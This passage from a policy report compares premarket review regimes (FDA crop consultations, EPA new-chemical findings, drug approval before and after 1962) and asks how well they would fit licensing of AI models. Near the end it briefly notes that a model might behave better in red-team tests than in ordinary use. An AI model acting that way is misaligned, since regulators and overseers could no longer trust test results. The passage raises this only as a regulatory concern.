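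Grain buyers have a reason to want developers to consult the FDA, because corn from many farms passes through the same elevators and ships, and one unwelcome variety can spoil a large quantity. In 2000 StarLink, an engineered corn that the EPA had cleared only for animal feed and other non-food uses, got into human food and set off large recalls, although nobody showed that it caused allergic reactions. A buyer who remembers StarLink would probably refuse a variety with no FDA letter, but direct evidence of such refusals is scarce. The Food Marketing Institute (2001), which represented food retailers, supported making notification compulsory, which suggests that companies further down the chain value the review. Pressure from grain buyers would not, however, explain why the developer of a purple tomato consulted.

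Export approvals are a better explanation for corn and soybeans. If a variety reaches a country that has not cleared it, American farmers can lose that market. But foreign governments don't simply accept the FDA's letter. Health Canada, for example, did its own assessment of the purple tomato. So exports mainly explain why developers produce the data. Once a company has prepared a full dossier for other countries, a summary for the FDA costs little more. The seed association also thinks the FDA's standing gives a product some "international credibility".

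The argument from liability is weaker. A closing letter gives no immunity from lawsuits. It might still help in court, since a jury could think badly of a developer that skipped a review all its competitors used, but this is speculation. The American Seed Trade Association lists transparency, confidence in the supply chain, less regulatory uncertainty and credibility abroad as benefits of consulting the FDA, but not legal protection.

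The compulsory reviews at the EPA and the Agriculture Department probably matter more. The EPA must clear any pesticide that a plant produces, and its review covers safety in food. A company that has to show its corn to the EPA anyway gains no secrecy by avoiding the FDA. But only some engineered crops produce a pesticide. The FDA's *Recently Published Biotechnology Consultations* lists 44 files from August 2017 to June 2025, and 17 of them involve insect resistance. Most of the others cover crops with no pesticide for the EPA to review, such as apples that don't brown and corn with short stalks.

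The Agriculture Department covers more crops but instead assesses whether the plant could pose a pest risk to other plants. It reviewed the purple tomato for that risk in 2022, as National Law Review's *USDA Issues Regulatory Status Response re GM Tomatoes* reports. The department's 2020 rule exempted many gene-edited plants until a federal court struck it down in December 2024. Neither agency can require a developer to consult the FDA, but together they make it hard to bring an engineered crop to market unnoticed.

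Consultation also requires little work from companies. The FDA estimates that a submission takes 150 hours on average, presumably not counting the experiments, and BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, says its members don't find the requests "unduly burdensome". The FDA can also treat a new protein as an unapproved additive and demand a petition, so a company that expects to return with another crop in a year or two has good reason to consult. However, a review that requires so little work may also miss problems.

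### What fourteen files contained

Gurian-Sherman's *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net* (2003) examined what developers had sent the FDA. Gurian-Sherman was a former EPA scientist working for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which wanted mandatory approval. He obtained the files for 14 of the 53 consultations the FDA completed between 1994 and 2001. He picked them to cover a range of crops, genes and companies, so they are not a random sample.

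In six of the 14 files the FDA had asked for more information, and in three of those six it did not get what it wanted:

- For MON 809, a corn in the same file as MON 810, the FDA asked about the nutritional make-up of the green parts that cattle eat. The developer had no such data.
- For another insect-resistant corn, the FDA said a nutritional analysis of the same parts would be "helpful". The developer sent figures for protein and argued that healthy growth implied normal nutrition.
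- For a third corn, the FDA recommended adding minimum and maximum values to the nutrient tables. The developer replied that this would "not significantly enhance the data set" and declined.

The refusal rate of 50 percent is based on only six files, and only the third case was a flat refusal. All three requests concerned nutrients, not suspected poisons or allergens. In the first case, the FDA had a partial remedy. It wrote a narrower letter saying it had no further questions about MON 809 grain, and left out the forage. The Biosafety Clearing-House entry also covers MON 809, and records the same approval "without conditions".

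The mistakes that the FDA apparently missed are more worrying than the refusals. One developer had put a protein from a bacterial virus into a tomato and a cantaloupe, and argued that people already consumed it because the virus lives in gut bacteria and drinking water. Gurian-Sherman read the papers it cited and found that they did not mention the virus or the protein in either place. For the cantaloupe, the company also tested how quickly simulated stomach fluid broke the protein down, because many allergens resist digestion. In earlier tests some known allergens had lasted only two minutes, but the company took its first measurement after five, so the test would have missed a protein that survived for three or four. He found no sign in the public files that FDA reviewers had questioned either point.

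Gurian-Sherman's files end in 2001, and practice may have improved since then. The cantaloupe file did not mention a standard search for short stretches of protein that match known allergens, whereas Norfolk ran that search on the purple tomato's new proteins. But one good file doesn't establish a trend, and the FDA's powers have not changed. Gurian-Sherman thought compulsory notification would not be enough, because the FDA would see every crop but still could not demand the underlying data.

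### The safety record

Gurian-Sherman also wrote that the engineered crops then on sale appeared safe to eat. This is the main reply that defenders of the system give to critics. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals*, they argue that no food safety problem is evident and that scientists generally agree these foods are no riskier than conventional ones. More evidence came in 2016, when a committee of the US National Academies compared disease trends in North America, where engineered foods were common, with those in western Europe, where they were rare. It found no differences it could attribute to the foods.

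This is strong evidence against any large or sudden harm from the crops people have eaten so far. Slow harm is harder to rule out, as with GRAS ingredients. For most of that time American labels did not identify engineered ingredients, so researchers could not easily compare people who ate a lot of them with people who ate few.

The record is also better evidence about the crops than about the FDA's review. Nobody would have fallen ill if consultation had caught every dangerous plant, or if developers had never submitted one. In the best-known near miss, a seed company moved a Brazil-nut protein into soybeans to improve animal feed. In the 1990s, standard laboratory tests that the company undertook without any order from the FDA showed that the protein was a major allergen, and the company dropped the project.

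A good record with simple changes also does not guarantee a good record with complex ones. According to the American Seed Trade Association, most consultations have concerned widely grown field crops whose developers were not trying to change their nutritional value. A plant with a heavily reworked metabolism could produce substances that nobody thought to measure.

### A lawsuit and an unfinished rule

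In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), public interest and religious groups argued that the 1992 policy was unlawful, and that the FDA should review engineered foods as additives and require labels on them. A federal district court in Washington ruled for the FDA that September. The judge deferred to the agency's view that engineered foods as a class do not need additive approval (Food Engineering, *Eye on Washington*, 2003). She also held that the FDA had not needed formal rulemaking, because the policy created only a rebuttable presumption and bound nobody. The court did not decide whether the foods were safe. A new challenger would have a somewhat better chance, since judges no longer owe agencies that kind of deference.

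Less than four months after winning in court, the FDA proposed to make notification compulsory. Its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) would have required developers to submit their data at least 120 days before sale. The agency had held three public meetings and received more than 35,000 comments. It heard no new scientific reason to doubt the safety of the foods on the market, but some people worried that companies might stop consulting the agency voluntarily. The FDA also expected genetic engineering to bring more unfamiliar substances into food, some of which would need approval as additives.

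The FDA stressed at the time that it was proposing notification, not a licence, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001). Its planned replies resembled the three GRAS letters, with a fourth for extending the review.

The FDA never finalised the rule, which it had proposed two days before a change of president. The agency had also weakened the case for urgency by saying it believed that every developer with a product on the American market had already consulted it. The rule would therefore have made a difference only if a future developer chose not to consult.

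The August 2026 proposal on GRAS notices may partly achieve the same result, because it exempts foods that have completed a crop consultation. If the FDA adopts it, a developer that skips the consultation might have to file a GRAS notice for its new protein instead.

### Gene-edited plants since 2024

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without leaving DNA from another species in it, so ordinary breeding could also have produced some edited plants. In February 2024, seven years after first asking for comments, the FDA issued guidance that applies the 1992 principles to gene-edited plants and adds a lighter option, the voluntary premarket meeting.

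The FDA still recommends a full consultation if an edit makes a protein resemble a known allergen, causes a more than negligible increase in a harmful substance or change in nutritional value, changes how people use the plant, or adds genes. For other edits it recommends the meeting. As with novel foods in Canada, much depends on who sorts the products, and here the developer first decides which group an edit belongs in.

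According to the seed association's guide, a meeting lasts 90 minutes, and the company presents slides and answers questions. As of September 2025, the FDA had not asked any developer to generate new data for a meeting. Companies could argue from published studies, comparisons with similar plants and even "hypothetical reasoning". Afterwards the FDA writes an internal memo and lists the meeting on its website, usually three to six months later, but it sends no closing letter. It first published that list in December 2024, according to National Law Review. FDA staff may decide after a meeting that the plant needs a full consultation, but they can only recommend one.

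## New chemicals in the United States before and after 2016

Developers of engineered crops may choose whether to consult the FDA, but a company must notify the EPA before making or importing a new industrial chemical in the United States. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 created this requirement, which covers chemicals such as solvents, dyes and ingredients of plastics, but not food, medicines or pesticides. Until 2016, the company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA objected. Congress then required the EPA to make a finding on each chemical before production starts, a change similar to the one it had made for medicines in 1962. This is a rare case of one agency reviewing the same kind of product under both no-objection review and licensing.

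### The 90-day rule

A company's notice described the chemical, its uses and the planned volume, and included any test results the company already had. The legal article *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that the company did not have to run new tests. It had little reason to run them voluntarily, since a long-term animal study can cost millions of dollars and a bad result might lead to restrictions. A clean result gained the company little because it could usually start after 90 days anyway. The EPA could order tests only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure would be substantial, and it often lacked the data to show either. In 2005 the GAO reported that only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety test data. A no-objection rule for AI models would create the same incentive to avoid testing unless it required developers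 to run specified tests.

EPA scientists made up for missing toxicity data by comparing a new chemical with known ones, called analogues, that shared the parts of its molecule most likely to cause harm. They assumed that the new chemical would be about as toxic. Many acrylates irritate the skin and lungs, for example, so a reviewer would suspect that a new acrylate did too. The scientists then estimated how much of the chemical workers and the public would encounter. Comparing molecules is cheap and fast, and the EPA still does it. It works less well for a chemical with no close analogues, and a small change in structure can make a large difference to toxicity.

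Under the old law, the EPA issued risk determinations for about 20 percent of new chemicals and "dropped" the other 80 percent from review, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The staff were satisfied with some of the dropped chemicals after a quick look. For others, the 90-day review period ended before the staff knew enough to be sure, Freedhoff (2026) told the Senate in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D*. She helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. The EPA did not have to publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many chemicals fell into each group.

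Freedhoff suggested that a stricter rule might have prevented some of the country's polluted sites, contaminated water and cancer clusters. That is plausible for chemicals introduced after 1976. But a rule on new chemicals would not have stopped lead and many other notorious pollutants, which were in use long before then.

### The findings required since 2016

President Obama signed the amendments, known as the Lautenberg Act, on 22 June 2016. The EPA must now reach one of five findings on each notice:

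| Finding | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Start without restrictions |
| Too little information to judge | Start under restrictions, or wait for test results |
| May present an unreasonable risk | Start under restrictions, or wait for test results |
| Substantial production and exposure | Start under restrictions |
| Presents an unreasonable risk | Start under restrictions, or not at all |

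The EPA usually imposes the restrictions through an order that binds only the company that sent the notice. It therefore often adds a "significant new use rule", which requires any company to notify the agency before using the chemical in ways the rule does not allow.

The EPA still has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. If it misses the deadline, it may have to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting.

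The EPA rarely refuses a new chemical outright. Between June 2016 and 1 April 2025 it completed 2,267 cases. It allowed 777 chemicals or new uses without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and companies withdrew 466 notices. It barred only 23, either permanently or until the company produced more data, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of those decisions. Some companies probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, as happens with GRAS notices, but the figures do not show how many.

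Companies can also apply for an exemption from full review, most often for chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less. These applications make up more than half of the total, and the EPA has granted about four in five of those it completed. For more than eight years after the reform, the old default still applied to these applications, so a company could start after 30 days if the EPA had not objected. Rules issued in December 2024 ended that default and made PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, ineligible for the exemptions. By then, according to Senator Jeff Merkley, the EPA had allowed about 600 PFAS under low-volume exemptions.

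### Slower reviews and more restrictions

GAO auditors reported in February 2023 that the EPA had met the 90-day limit in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's main trade group, counted 446 active notices in January 2026. Of these, 409 had passed 90 days and 307 had waited a year or more.

The backlog has barely changed since. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts it at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026. The EPA counted 564 in April 2025, including exemption applications. Eighteen notices that arrived in fiscal year 2025 received a decision in less than six months on average, when the usual wait was several years. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell sees this as promising, but the average covers only notices that were both submitted and decided within that year, so it excludes the slower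 ones.

Restrictions have also become more common. Before 2016 the EPA made formal determinations on only a fifth of notices, so it can hardly have restricted more than that. Since then it has restricted or barred 57 percent of the chemicals and uses on which it made a finding. The share allowed without restrictions has varied widely, as these figures calculated from the EPA's statistics show (they leave out withdrawn notices):

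| Fiscal year | Findings made | Allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 357 | 22% |
| 2018 | 193 | 22% |
| 2019 | 348 | 77% |
| 2020 | 270 | 66% |
| 2021 | 136 | 58% |
| 2022 | 117 | 29% |
| 2023 | 106 | 19% |
| 2024 | 182 | 22% |

The statute did not change in those years, so the change must come mainly from how officials applied it, or from the mix of chemicals. The largest jump happened within the first Trump administration. Part of it reflects how the EPA labeled its decisions. The agency had begun to find some chemicals "not likely" to pose a risk while limiting other possible uses through a separate significant new use rule, a practice the Biden administration stopped in 2021. Richard Engler, a former EPA chemist now at Bergeson & Campbell who speaks for a coalition of chemical companies, counts those rules as restrictions and put the restricted share at 85 to 90 percent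 across four administrations.

### Separating the rule from staff, fees and politics

The 2016 amendments required the EPA to make about five times as many determinations. Freedhoff recalled that while Congress was negotiating the law, the EPA had advised that the changes would only write its existing practice into law. Early in the Biden administration, she told Congress that the new chemicals programme had about half the resources it needed. Congress then provided more money, but she thought the shortfall was largely unchanged. In the year before her testimony in March 2026, about a quarter of the EPA's staff left, and the part that administers TSCA lost about 40 of its roughly 360 people.

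Under the old rule, a shortage of reviewers meant that more chemicals went on sale without a full review, whereas now it means that more companies wait. The default rule determines whom understaffing harms, and the budget largely determines how much. Four administrations, from both parties, have missed the deadlines, so no single administration's politics can be the main cause.

A shortage of money only partly explains the delays. The GAO also criticised the EPA's workforce planning, and Senator John Curtis complained that the agency had left positions unfilled even when Congress had provided the funds. In April 2025, about a third of the pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Better management can also shorten reviews. Under Biden, the EPA gave priority to chemicals for making computer chips and standardised their assessment, which cut their review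 time to about a third of that for other chemicals.

A fee increase makes it hard to tell whether the new rule discouraged companies from developing chemicals. Companies sent 450 notices in fiscal year 2017 and 192 in 2024, but most of the drop came in fiscal year 2019, just as the EPA raised its standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000. Some companies may have hurried to file before the increase, or stopped filing for chemicals they might never make. The number of new chemicals that companies reported starting to make or import also fell, from 289 to 124. This is better evidence for industry's case, although many of the 289 had probably cleared review under the old rule.

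### Industry's case against the new rule

Industry complains mainly that the EPA restricts chemicals because they are hazardous, even when few people will be exposed to them. In March, Engler told the Senate's environment committee that this was like requiring every swimmer to use a shark cage because sharks also live in the ocean (*A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). He said many companies had given up on the American market and registered their products in Europe, Canada or Asia, where reviews are more predictable. Senator Kevin Cramer mentioned a company that labels its newest products "non-TSCA" because it sells them everywhere except the United States.

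Delay can also harm health. When the law took effect, Congress let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without review. A manufacturer can keep selling an old solvent that the EPA has never assessed while a safer replacement waits two years for a finding. Curtis gave the example of aircraft that must use a chemical that is worse for the environment in the cargo hold, although the EPA has allowed a safer one in the passenger cabin. Any regime that is stricter with new products than with old ones has this problem, and a licence for new AI models would too if older models stayed in use without review.

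Most of the evidence for lost innovation comes from companies with an interest in looser rules. In *EPA's New Chemicals Program Stifling U.S. Innovation*, for instance, the American Chemistry Council relies on a survey of its own members. Nobody has counted the safer products that never reached the market, and counting them would be hard. Still, waits of a year or more are well documented, and they very likely have some effect on what companies choose to develop.

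### Pressure on reviewers

Health groups and EPA whistleblowers worry instead that the agency clears chemicals it shouldn't. In 2021 several scientists in the new chemicals office complained that managers had removed hazards from their assessments and pressed them to find chemicals safe. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, represented them. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists.

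PEER also blames companies for the delays. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* quotes PEER's Kyla Bennett, who said that 36 scientists handled all the requests and that, for some assessments, they received only the chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. If that is right, the 2016 law did not fully solve the old problem of missing data. It gave companies a reason to provide more data, because submitting too little can now delay their product, but it still did not require a standard set of tests with each notice.

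A formal finding can also be wrong. In 2022 the EPA approved fuels that Chevron planned to make from waste plastic in Mississippi. EPA staff had calculated that lifelong exposure to air pollution from one of the fuels would cause cancer in one in four people. The agency later said the estimate was much too high, and it withdrew the approval in 2024 after a community group sued.

Under the old rule, a manager who wanted to please a company could let the 90 days run out. Now someone has to issue a finding in the agency's name, and scientists, journalists and courts can challenge it. The pressure remains, but the result is easier to trace.

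### Attempts to amend the law in 2026

The EPA's authority to collect fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reopen the law. House Republicans released a draft in January and Senate Republicans another in February.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would keep the default rule. If the EPA missed a deadline, the company would still have to wait, though the agency's head would have to explain the delay in writing. But the draft would move much of the burden of proof to the EPA. To restrict a chemical while waiting for more data, the agency would have to find that an unreasonable risk was "more likely than not" to occur, and even then the draft would change its duty to act ("shall") into an option ("may"). A lack of information would apparently no longer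 be enough by itself to justify an order.

The Senate draft uses a similar test. Senator Alex Padilla objected that it would not let the EPA restrict a chemical with a 45 percent chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that the agency now demands something like 99 percent confidence that a chemical will do no harm.

The Senate draft was less clear about what it would allow if the EPA ran out of time. Freedhoff warned that if a chemical could then go on sale, the country would return to the system it had before 2016. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse added that a company could withhold information until the deadline passed and win automatic approval. Engler said his coalition doesn't want "bad decisions faster" and that the EPA might need more time. He did not ask for a fixed 90-day deadline.

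The Senate draft would also let companies hire accredited outside assessors to review risk assessments. Senator Angela Alsobrooks compared this arrangement to the GRAS system. Freedhoff worried that the same consultancy might help write a company's submission and then assess it. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

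Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* that, with elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees only until 11 December. In November the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but probably won't make larger changes. Whitehouse says the fees pay for a quarter of the new chemicals programme. If they lapse, companies will still need an EPA finding before they can start production, but the agency will have less money to make one.

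## Drug approval: from automatic clearance to a licence, and its fit to AI

Congress changed the rule for new drugs in 1962, half a century before it made the same change for chemicals. From 1938 to 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. Since then, it has needed the FDA's approval. People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean the later system, but the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, its most famous success, under the earlier one.

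### The 1938 law

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, across the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing AI models, opens with this case and recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the drug's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. No law required safety tests. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

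Congress responded in June 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (text reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018). A company had to file an application with its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed labels. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government acted first. Officials could postpone that date to as late as 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. The FDA's own history, *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, calls this "pre-market approval", although an application could take effect without the government explicitly approving it.

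The maker still bore the burden of proof. Officials had to refuse an application if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", or if they had too little information to decide. *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, a Scientific American podcast episode, makes the common mistake of saying that the FDA needed proof of danger to reject a drug.

### How Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. In an oral history interview for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors assigned her the application for thalidomide a month later because she was new and a sleeping pill looked easy to review. Europeans had been taking the drug since about 1957, and the William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell it in the United States.

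All three reviewers of the four-volume application found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival of large doses might be weak evidence that it was safe for people. Kelsey, who reviewed the human studies, thought many of the reports Merrell had sent from about thirty doctors were closer to testimonials than to science.

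Reviewers had sixty days to act on an application. If they forgot one, the drug cleared automatically, and Kelsey understood that this had happened once. To prevent it, the office sent reviewers a reminder on day 59. A reviewer could stop the sixty-day count by telling the company in writing that its application was incomplete and what was missing. Kelsey sent her first such letter on 10 November 1960. When Merrell supplied more material, a new sixty-day period began, and she found the application incomplete again.

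Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could injure an adult's nerves within months might also harm a fetus, and she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had studied it only in late pregnancy.

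She did not predict that babies would be born with missing limbs, and did not know that German doctors were already seeing more such births. The German manufacturer told Merrell on 29 November 1961 that it was withdrawing the drug, and Murray telephoned the FDA the next day, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

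The historian Warsh (2018) points out that accounts of a lone woman facing down a drug company leave out the rest of the review team and the new professional standards they applied. The result also depended on luck. Merrell had agreed to print warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, but never quite met the FDA's other demands. A better-prepared company might have won clearance in the summer of 1961. Thalidomide would then have gone on sale with a warning that could not help a woman who did not yet know she was pregnant.

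Even under a no-objection law, the FDA could keep thalidomide off the market for more than a year without proving that it was dangerous. Merrell had to notify the agency, the agency could refuse a drug for lack of evidence, and each "incomplete" letter gave the reviewers more time. Companies have no such duty to notify under the GRAS system, and the old chemicals law rarely let the EPA act on missing evidence alone.

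### A thousand doctors

The 1938 law exempted drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts, and the FDA knew little about who was testing which drugs. Merrell's application named thirty or forty investigators. In April 1962 the FDA asked for a full list and learned that the company had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors. Sales representatives had told doctors that approval was almost certain and that they did not need to worry much about keeping records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

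FDA staff then contacted the doctors one by one. Kelsey recalled that the agency identified about 17 affected births in the United States. About half of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and most of the others had received it from Merrell's trial supplies. The count left out miscarriages and stillbirths, and she did not claim it was complete.

The hidden distribution also misled a German researcher, H. Weicker. He had written to American medical centres asking about limb defects, and only one, in Cincinnati, reported an increase. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States and expected many more cases if it was to blame, so he discounted the result.

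### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to reform the drug laws for years. After the *Washington Post* reported on thalidomide in the summer of 1962, the opposition collapsed and Congress passed his amendments unanimously. The table compares the 1938 law with the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962):

| | 1938 law | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| If the FDA does not answer | The company may sell, normally from day 60 | The company must wait |
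| What the maker must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works |
| Grounds for removing a drug | New evidence shows it is unsafe, or the application contained a false statement | New evidence means it is no longer "shown to be safe", or there is too little evidence that it works |
| Emergency powers over new drugs | Suspension only after notice and a hearing | Immediate suspension for an "imminent hazard" |
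| Human trials | Qualified experts are exempt from the application rule | The FDA may require animal tests, records and reports; doctors must normally obtain consent |

The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but missing the deadline did not clear the drug. To show that a drug worked, a company needed "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, and testimonials were no longer enough.

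The effectiveness requirement addressed the many drugs on sale that did nothing useful. The FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 2,225 of them effective and 1,051 not. The requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. The rules on trials addressed the harm that thalidomide had caused in the United States.

Because of a change in the grounds for removal, the manufacturer's burden of proof now continues after a drug goes on sale. Under the 1938 law, to remove a drug from the market, the FDA generally had to show that it was dangerous. Since 1962, it has been enough that new evidence undermines the case for safety. For an AI model whose users discover new abilities after release, the standard for removal could matter as much as the rule for release.

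### The 30-day rule for human trials

The licensing system still includes a no-objection step. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people, it sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives these unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA added this waiting period by regulation after the 1962 amendments, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1997.

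The FDA can put a trial on hold if the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if the company has sent too little information to judge the risk. The company cannot proceed until the agency lifts the hold. The rule resembles the 1938 law because the company can go ahead if the agency does not respond, but the agency can block it for lack of evidence.

A missed objection has smaller consequences here. A first trial usually involves a few dozen people who have agreed to take part. An ethics board must also approve the trial, the company must report serious side effects, and the drug still needs a licence before it goes on sale. An AI regulator could similarly allow a developer to give a model to a limited group of vetted testers unless the regulator objected within 30 days, and require approval before general release. This would work only if the developer could contain the model during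 the trial, because a thief who copied its weights would not be bound by the trial's limits.

### Did licensing reduce the number of new drugs?

The best-known case against the 1962 law is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman. He counted about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, he projected forward the pre-1962 relationship between the number of new drugs and the growth of drug sales, and got roughly as many as before.

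The loss would matter less if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman assumed that doctors gradually stop prescribing drugs that do not work, so he compared how sales changed after launch for drugs introduced before and after the law. He found little sign that the earlier drugs had been worse. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

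His method attributes to the law nearly everything that drug sales cannot explain. But the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. His count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Prescriptions are also weak evidence that a drug works, since doctors had been prescribing many of the 1,051 ineffective products for years.

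A comparison with Britain, where review was voluntary for most of the 1960s, deals with some of these problems. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows what would have happened anyway, something specific to the United States halved the productivity of drug research. The 1962 law is the obvious candidate, and it probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially, though by less than Peltzman thought.

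### Drugs approved just before a deadline

By the late 1980s patients and companies were complaining about slow reviews. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law forces the agency to meet these targets, and missing one does not allow the drug to go on sale.

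Even so, the targets seem to have affected decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that after 1992 approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95 percent confidence interval |
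|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. The real effect on withdrawals could be small or very large.

The FDA challenged the findings with its own statistics, as CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported. Agency staff later wrote to the journal that the researchers had some dates wrong, and that the association weakened once staff corrected these. Carpenter's team revised its data and stood by the main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in a larger dataset, and suggested that deadlines cut short reviewers' discussion late in the process.

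Drugs with ambiguous evidence may also take longer to review, and so be decided near the deadline even if nobody hurries. This could explain part of the difference, but it is less convincing as a full explanation, because the hardest cases should run past the deadline, and the comparison group, which did better, included those drugs.

The researchers, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". Their results suggest that licensing does not remove time pressure, even when the law lets the regulator take longer. The pressure would probably be worse in AI, where products go out of date faster.

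### What approval regulation requires

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, later considered whether the agency's methods would suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. This definition excludes rules that require tests without a veto and licences that a company can get by filling in a form.

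The required tests and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would want for its own purposes, so the company runs more tests. The company also has reason to behave well, because newer drugs tend to earn more than old ones and it will soon need another approval. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

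Licensing works for drugs because of several features of the industry. A molecule is a definite object, and the FDA knows which company is developing it. Reviewers know from long experience which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how common they are from trials in many people. A clinical trial involves hospitals, doctors and funders, so it is hard to hide. Insurers generally don't pay for unapproved drugs, and doctors have professional reasons not to prescribe them. Many of these conditions developed partly because of regulation, so their absence in AI today does not show that they could never exist there.

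### Where AI fits badly

A drug stays the same after approval, but an AI model often does not. Its developer updates it, and other companies retrain it on their data or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Each change can make it more dangerous. If the regulator required approval for every change, it would face an unmanageable number of applications. If it exempted changes, a company could get approval for a safe model and then turn it into a risky one. Evidence is also harder to combine for AI than for drugs, because thousands of patients take the same molecule, whereas reports about an AI system may concern many versions of it.

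A trained model can also be dangerous before release because someone can steal the file, whereas a failed drug rarely harms anyone once it is shelved. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer might need approval for a large training run, before there is a finished product to test.

Carpenter and Ezell regard uncertainty about the risks as a more serious difficulty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. With advanced AI, even the list may be incomplete. Testers look for dangerous behaviour by attacking a model in every way they can think of, a practice called red-teaming. They compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model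 might also learn to behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

Harms from AI can also spread to people who never used the model. A sleeping pill mostly endangers the person who takes it (or, as with thalidomide, her child), so researchers can measure its risks in a trial of limited size, but no trial can measure how often a model would help someone start an epidemic. Because a model built in one country can cause harm in another, a strict American rule on AI would protect Americans less than a strict drug law does. Infectious diseases create similar problems for regulators of vaccines and other biological products, but specialists usually know at least some of the warning signs.

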